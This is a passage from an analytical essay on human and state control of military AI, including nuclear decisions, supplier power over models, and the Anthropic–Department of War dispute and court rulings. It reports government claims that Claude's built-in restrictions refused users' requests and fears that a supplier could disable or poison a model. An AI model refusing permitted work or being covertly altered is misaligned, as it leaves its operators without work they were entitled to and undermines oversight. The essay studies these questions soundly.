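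Speed weakens parliamentary control as well. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. At the pace of the first day in Iran, US forces would strike about 2,000 targets before that deadline. The law also depends on what counts as hostilities. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that US participation in bombing Libya did not count, partly because US forces faced little risk of casualties. If machines do most of the fighting, a president could make this argument about much larger wars, even if a human approves every strike.

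### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for reserving a decision for an official, because a single order could end the state the official serves. DiNapoli notes that a 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress adopted a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such a decision.

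When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). An official Chinese summary included the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

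The Lima sentence covers less than the American framework, because it mentions the decision but not the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. If software had passed the warning straight to the Kremlin, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the decision, but they would have made it within minutes on the basis of a false report. Militaries face pressure to automate this earlier stage. DiNapoli quotes the general in charge of North American aerospace defence, who told senators in 2020 that some military systems needed to move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop" to keep up.

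Human control can also exist without democratic control. An American president can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary. An elected official would be giving the order, as the public-function argument requires, but nobody could hold the president to account in time to stop the strike.

#### Why agreement came more easily here

The two governments have agreed on little else about nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus that year. The paper still suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements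 on either subject alone.

The main reason is probably that the promise in Lima took nothing from leaders who personally control nuclear weapons and have no wish to give that power to a machine. A similar promise about drones would limit weapons that both countries' armed forces are building to gain an advantage. Nuclear decisions also allow more time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves a president a few minutes to decide, whereas a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. Each country is also exposed to the other's nuclear mistakes, since a false alarm in Beijing could destroy American cities, while conventional targeting errors mostly kill people on the other side.

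The agreement was also easy to reach because it was vague. It defined neither "human control" nor "decision", and provided no way to check whether either side complied.

None of these reasons depends on the idea that only officials can act in the public's name. The White House presented the statement as a step on AI risk, and the Chinese government does not answer to voters as an American president does. The agreement is good evidence that rivals can both want human control, but it doesn't show that they want it for the reason given in premise 4.

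Donald Trump and Xi Jinping extended the idea when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agreement as covering "major" decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

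If a rule for every decision required a person to approve each shot, it would ban a ship's automatic gun, while a rule for major decisions might leave out most air strikes. "Involved" is a weaker word than the "control" that Biden and Xi chose, because an officer who approves a name every 20 seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it. It is clear which official has to decide on using nuclear weapons, but for other military uses of AI, the two governments would still have to say which officer decides, about what, and with how much time.

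## State control of military AI against its suppliers

An official can have the final say on every strike without controlling what the military's software does. Suppose the company that makes the bridge-ranking software updates it to leave out any bridge that carries a water main. The general still approves each strike, but now chooses from a list shaped by the company's view of what is worth destroying. The rule may be humane, but no official adopted it, and the general may not know it exists. A supplier, as well as a machine, can therefore take over the state authority that premise 4 requires.

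### Six powers and five ways to lose them

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define decision sovereignty as a state's authoritative control over six elements of a decision that AI supports:

| Element | What the state controls |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which military actions |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles a task, and what replaces it if it fails |
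| Version | When to install, keep, reverse or replace a version of a model |
| Constraint | What the system refuses to do, and when it refers a case to someone senior |
| Audit | The logs and other records that reviewers need |
| Action | Who gives final approval, especially for lethal force |

They also describe five ways in which a supplier can shape military decisions without formal command authority or bad intent. A supplier can build refusals into the model or its terms of service, as with the water mains. It can update the model, which may change the model's recommendations and the kinds of errors it makes. It can suspend the service or raise the price, and the possibility of either gives it bargaining power. It may also be the only party able to explain why the model left something out. Finally, officers and buyers gradually get used to a dominant product and start to plan around what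 it does well.

The paper is conceptual and tests none of its proposals. Wei and Shu base them on their own design, the "Energetic Paradigm", and keep how it works secret, so readers can't check whether a system built this way would keep running after a supplier left. Their list of six elements is still useful for finding out who controls each one, but it sets no minimum for any of them, so an army that controls five can't use it to judge whether that is enough.

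### Two limits in a contract

Wei and Shu wrote in response to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

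Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see what military users typed into Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, or alter the model once it was running on the department's systems.

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot platform, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to include "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out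 that the threat to use the Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on them. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The war in Iran began on 28 February.

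On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified the designation, sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

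Hegseth had used two statutes. Congress requires challenges under one of them to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

The statute in the San Francisco case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August District Judge Rita Lin ruled that it is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The department had first warned that the company could disable Claude during an operation, but dropped this claim after Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it had no access to deployed models. The department then relied on a narrower fear, that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin found no basis for suspecting this, and concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it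 in public. Her ruling covered the designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the agencies' compliance with Trump's order, but she wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The other statute, from 2018, has a broader definition that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation overseas, so the department could not be sure that the model would perform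 as needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it found that the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on its support for regulating AI.

The San Francisco ruling describes some of this evidence differently. In that case, the government repeatedly cited an incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, but the agency was using the commercial version, which has safeguards that Claude Gov lacks. The district court found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection.

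Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the Washington decision. She had already criticised Hegseth's designation at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Outside critics also attacked the majority's reading of the 2018 law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority used a dictionary to define key terms, when Congress's own statements describe different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, states its main complaint in the title of its critique, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

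On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. In the meantime the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but the August ruling stops it from enforcing the much wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

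The two courts therefore answered different questions. The San Francisco court considered whether the government had lawful grounds for treating a company that argued with it as a potential saboteur, while the Washington court considered whether the secretary could reasonably regard Claude as a risk to the department's systems. Neither ruled on whether autonomous weapons are lawful, whether Claude could operate one reliably, or how much human judgement an attack requires. Either court could rule for or against Anthropic regardless of whether the company is right about the weapons.

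### Who decides which lawful uses to allow

The government's case rests on democratic authority, because voters can remove a president who misuses military AI but not a company's chief executive. If every supplier set its own forbidden uses, officers would also have to remember which model they could use for which task, perhaps during a battle. Thayer (2026), who wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that no supplier should have a "private veto over lawful operations". The majority in that case also took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

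The best evidence for the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the two limits. No commander could accept that condition during a missile attack. The district court instead read the exchange as an offer to relax the limits in particular cases, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

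Even on the government's account, a contractual limit gives a supplier a veto only if the state can't do without that supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. If so, the department could have let the contract end, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Democratic authority is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms, but it does not by itself justify forbidding other companies to trade with Anthropic. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised that order.

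Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. The company considered lethal autonomous warfare beyond what Claude could do reliably. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer that believes a plane will break up when landing on a carrier may refuse to sell it for that purpose, and the refusal would not put the manufacturer in command of the navy. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

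This argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on mass surveillance. If tests showed that Claude could run an autonomous weapon safely, the technical objection would disappear. The objection to mass surveillance is largely political, since Anthropic believed AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also said dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A business may decline work on such grounds, but its engineers have no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

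Another argument for the company's position is that a requirement of lawful use leaves the degree of human control largely open. Existing law doesn't specify how closely a person must examine an attack, and the department is revising its own policy of "appropriate" human judgement. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore accepts whatever the department's lawyers conclude is lawful, now or later. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that is the department's settled view, the limit on weapons would have restricted it little in practice, and the dispute was mainly over who could change the rule.

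A company's contract is a weak way to protect human control. Anthropic's limit covered only its own models, and the company could not see whether the military respected it. The department could replace Claude with a model whose maker set no such limit. Congress could instead require human approval for defined kinds of attack. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would then be subject to that requirement, whichever company supplied the model.

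### Buying AI from another country

A state that buys military AI from abroad depends on a foreign company and on the government that regulates that company. The buyer's citizens can't vote in the supplier country's elections, and the buyer may have no standing in that country's courts.

This kind of dependence has already affected Ukraine. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to activate Starlink, his company's satellite service, near Crimea for what he believed was an attack on the Russian fleet. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. Both cases show that a country's officers can approve an operation and still need the consent of a foreign company or government to carry it out, although neither case depended on an AI model.

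With AI, a supplier can also change what officers see without stopping the operation. Suppose a small country rents a targeting model that runs on servers abroad. The supplier's government wants to avoid a wider war and orders the company to stop the model from identifying targets near a certain border. The software still produces lists, so officers may take the lack of targets there as evidence that the border is quiet.

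A dispute can also affect a buyer that has no part in it. NATO has bought Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American company that began offering Claude to defence customers in 2024, as Wei and Shu note. If an ally's version of such a platform had relied on Claude, Hegseth's order would have pressed its supplier to remove the model or lose American military business, and the ally's government would have had no say. Even within the United States, trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members might have to re-engineer products to keep their contracts.

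Conditions imposed by a foreign supplier can sometimes be beneficial. An exporting state could require a person to examine every target its software proposes, and end an army's access to the software if it ignored the rule. The buyer would lose some decision sovereignty, but the people on its target lists would be safer. If the buyer's own law already required the same check, the buyer would have little basis for calling the condition an attack on its independence.

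### What independence costs

Wei and Shu accept that ending dependence on commercial suppliers may be unrealistic. They want a state-owned layer of software between the models and the people who act on their output, so that the state can replace a model without rebuilding the whole system. Buyers would ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Allies could use different models as long as they shared rules for records and human approval.

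#### Replaceable models

Models can be substituted for one another only if they all deliver their output in the same format, but models that share a format can still make very different mistakes. In the earlier mass-screening example, 48 percent of the names on the list were correct. Suppose a substitute found just as many fighters but wrongly flagged 2 percent of everyone else instead of 1 percent. Its list would look the same on the officer's screen but would contain 900 correct names and 1,980 false ones, so only 31 percent would be correct.

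The state must test every spare model as thoroughly as the one in use. Showing that a version fails less than 0.1 percent of the time takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. An army with three models, each updated four times a year, would need about 36,000 trials a year, plus legal reviews of any important changes. The spare must also be independent of whatever could make the first model unavailable. A US ally that replaces one American model with another is protected if the first company goes bankrupt, but not if Washington restricts exports.

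The oldest fallback is to work without the software, but that takes many more people. With Maven's help, about 20 people matched the work of a targeting cell of 2,000, which they could not do by hand. An army can keep extra staff, which is expensive, or plan to strike fewer targets until it has a replacement.

#### Fixed versions

A state can protect its army against a surprise update in the middle of a campaign by insisting on an AI model that changes only when its own officials install a new version. The Pentagon already had much of this control over Claude. The district court found that deployed models were static, and that the department and outside cloud providers tested each new model before approving it.

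Freezing a model at one version preserves its faults, including any refusals that the supplier trained into it, and gives the enemy longer to learn how to deceive it. If a new kind of camouflage makes the software mistake buses for troop carriers, keeping the old version may be more dangerous than updating it. The state therefore needs a fast way to approve urgent corrections and a supplier still willing to provide them.

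#### Logs that the state holds

If the military keeps the logs on its own systems, a supplier cannot read the military's plans or withhold the evidence after a bad strike. But the supplier also cannot see how the military uses its model, so it may never learn about errors that it could fix, and it cannot tell whether officers have broken the terms of use. The armed forces then hold all the evidence about their own conduct, so an inspector or a legislative committee needs a right to read the logs.

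#### Domestic development

A government that builds its own model controls how it is trained, what it refuses to do and when it is updated. This is realistic for a narrow task such as recognising tanks in drone footage. A general model that rivals the best commercial ones needs scarce engineers and enormous computing power, and would almost certainly cost far more than the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's agreement. Most states would get a weaker model, and if it mistook civilians for fighters more often, more civilians could be killed. The state might still depend on foreign chips.

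Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A state can run a copy on its own computers, and nobody can switch it off remotely. The copy still reflects the developer's training choices, which may include hidden flaws, and the state has to test and maintain it itself. For a country with a modest budget, keeping a fixed copy of a good model and a tested substitute is probably a better investment than building everything at home.

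### State control without human control

A state could adopt all these measures and still kill people whose cases no official has considered. According to the 2024 press reports, the Israeli army's own intelligence unit developed Lavender, so no outside company could withdraw it or set the rules for its use. If the disputed reports that approvals took 20 seconds are also right, the army controlled the system, but humans had very little control over individual attacks.

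Several foreign navies use the American-made Phalanx gun. On an empty sea, a captain in one of these navies can have meaningful control over the gun even if the captain's country depends on American spare parts and software.

Wei and Shu recognise part of this difference. They write that a person can be nominally in the loop while a supplier determines the available options, and they want people to be able to reject an output, trace its origins and send difficult cases to senior staff. But their "action" element requires only that the state control final approval, a requirement that an officer approving a name every 20 seconds could meet. Their ban on letting a model's output directly trigger lethal force is stricter. It would rule out using a model to run a ship's automatic defences, even if the captain understood the risks and had set tight limits.

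Greater state control of military AI can reduce human control over attacks. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, even if American law allowed it. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" gives the department more decision sovereignty, because officials alone decide whether a person must approve each attack. If they don't require approval, the state will have full control of a weapon that chooses its own targets.
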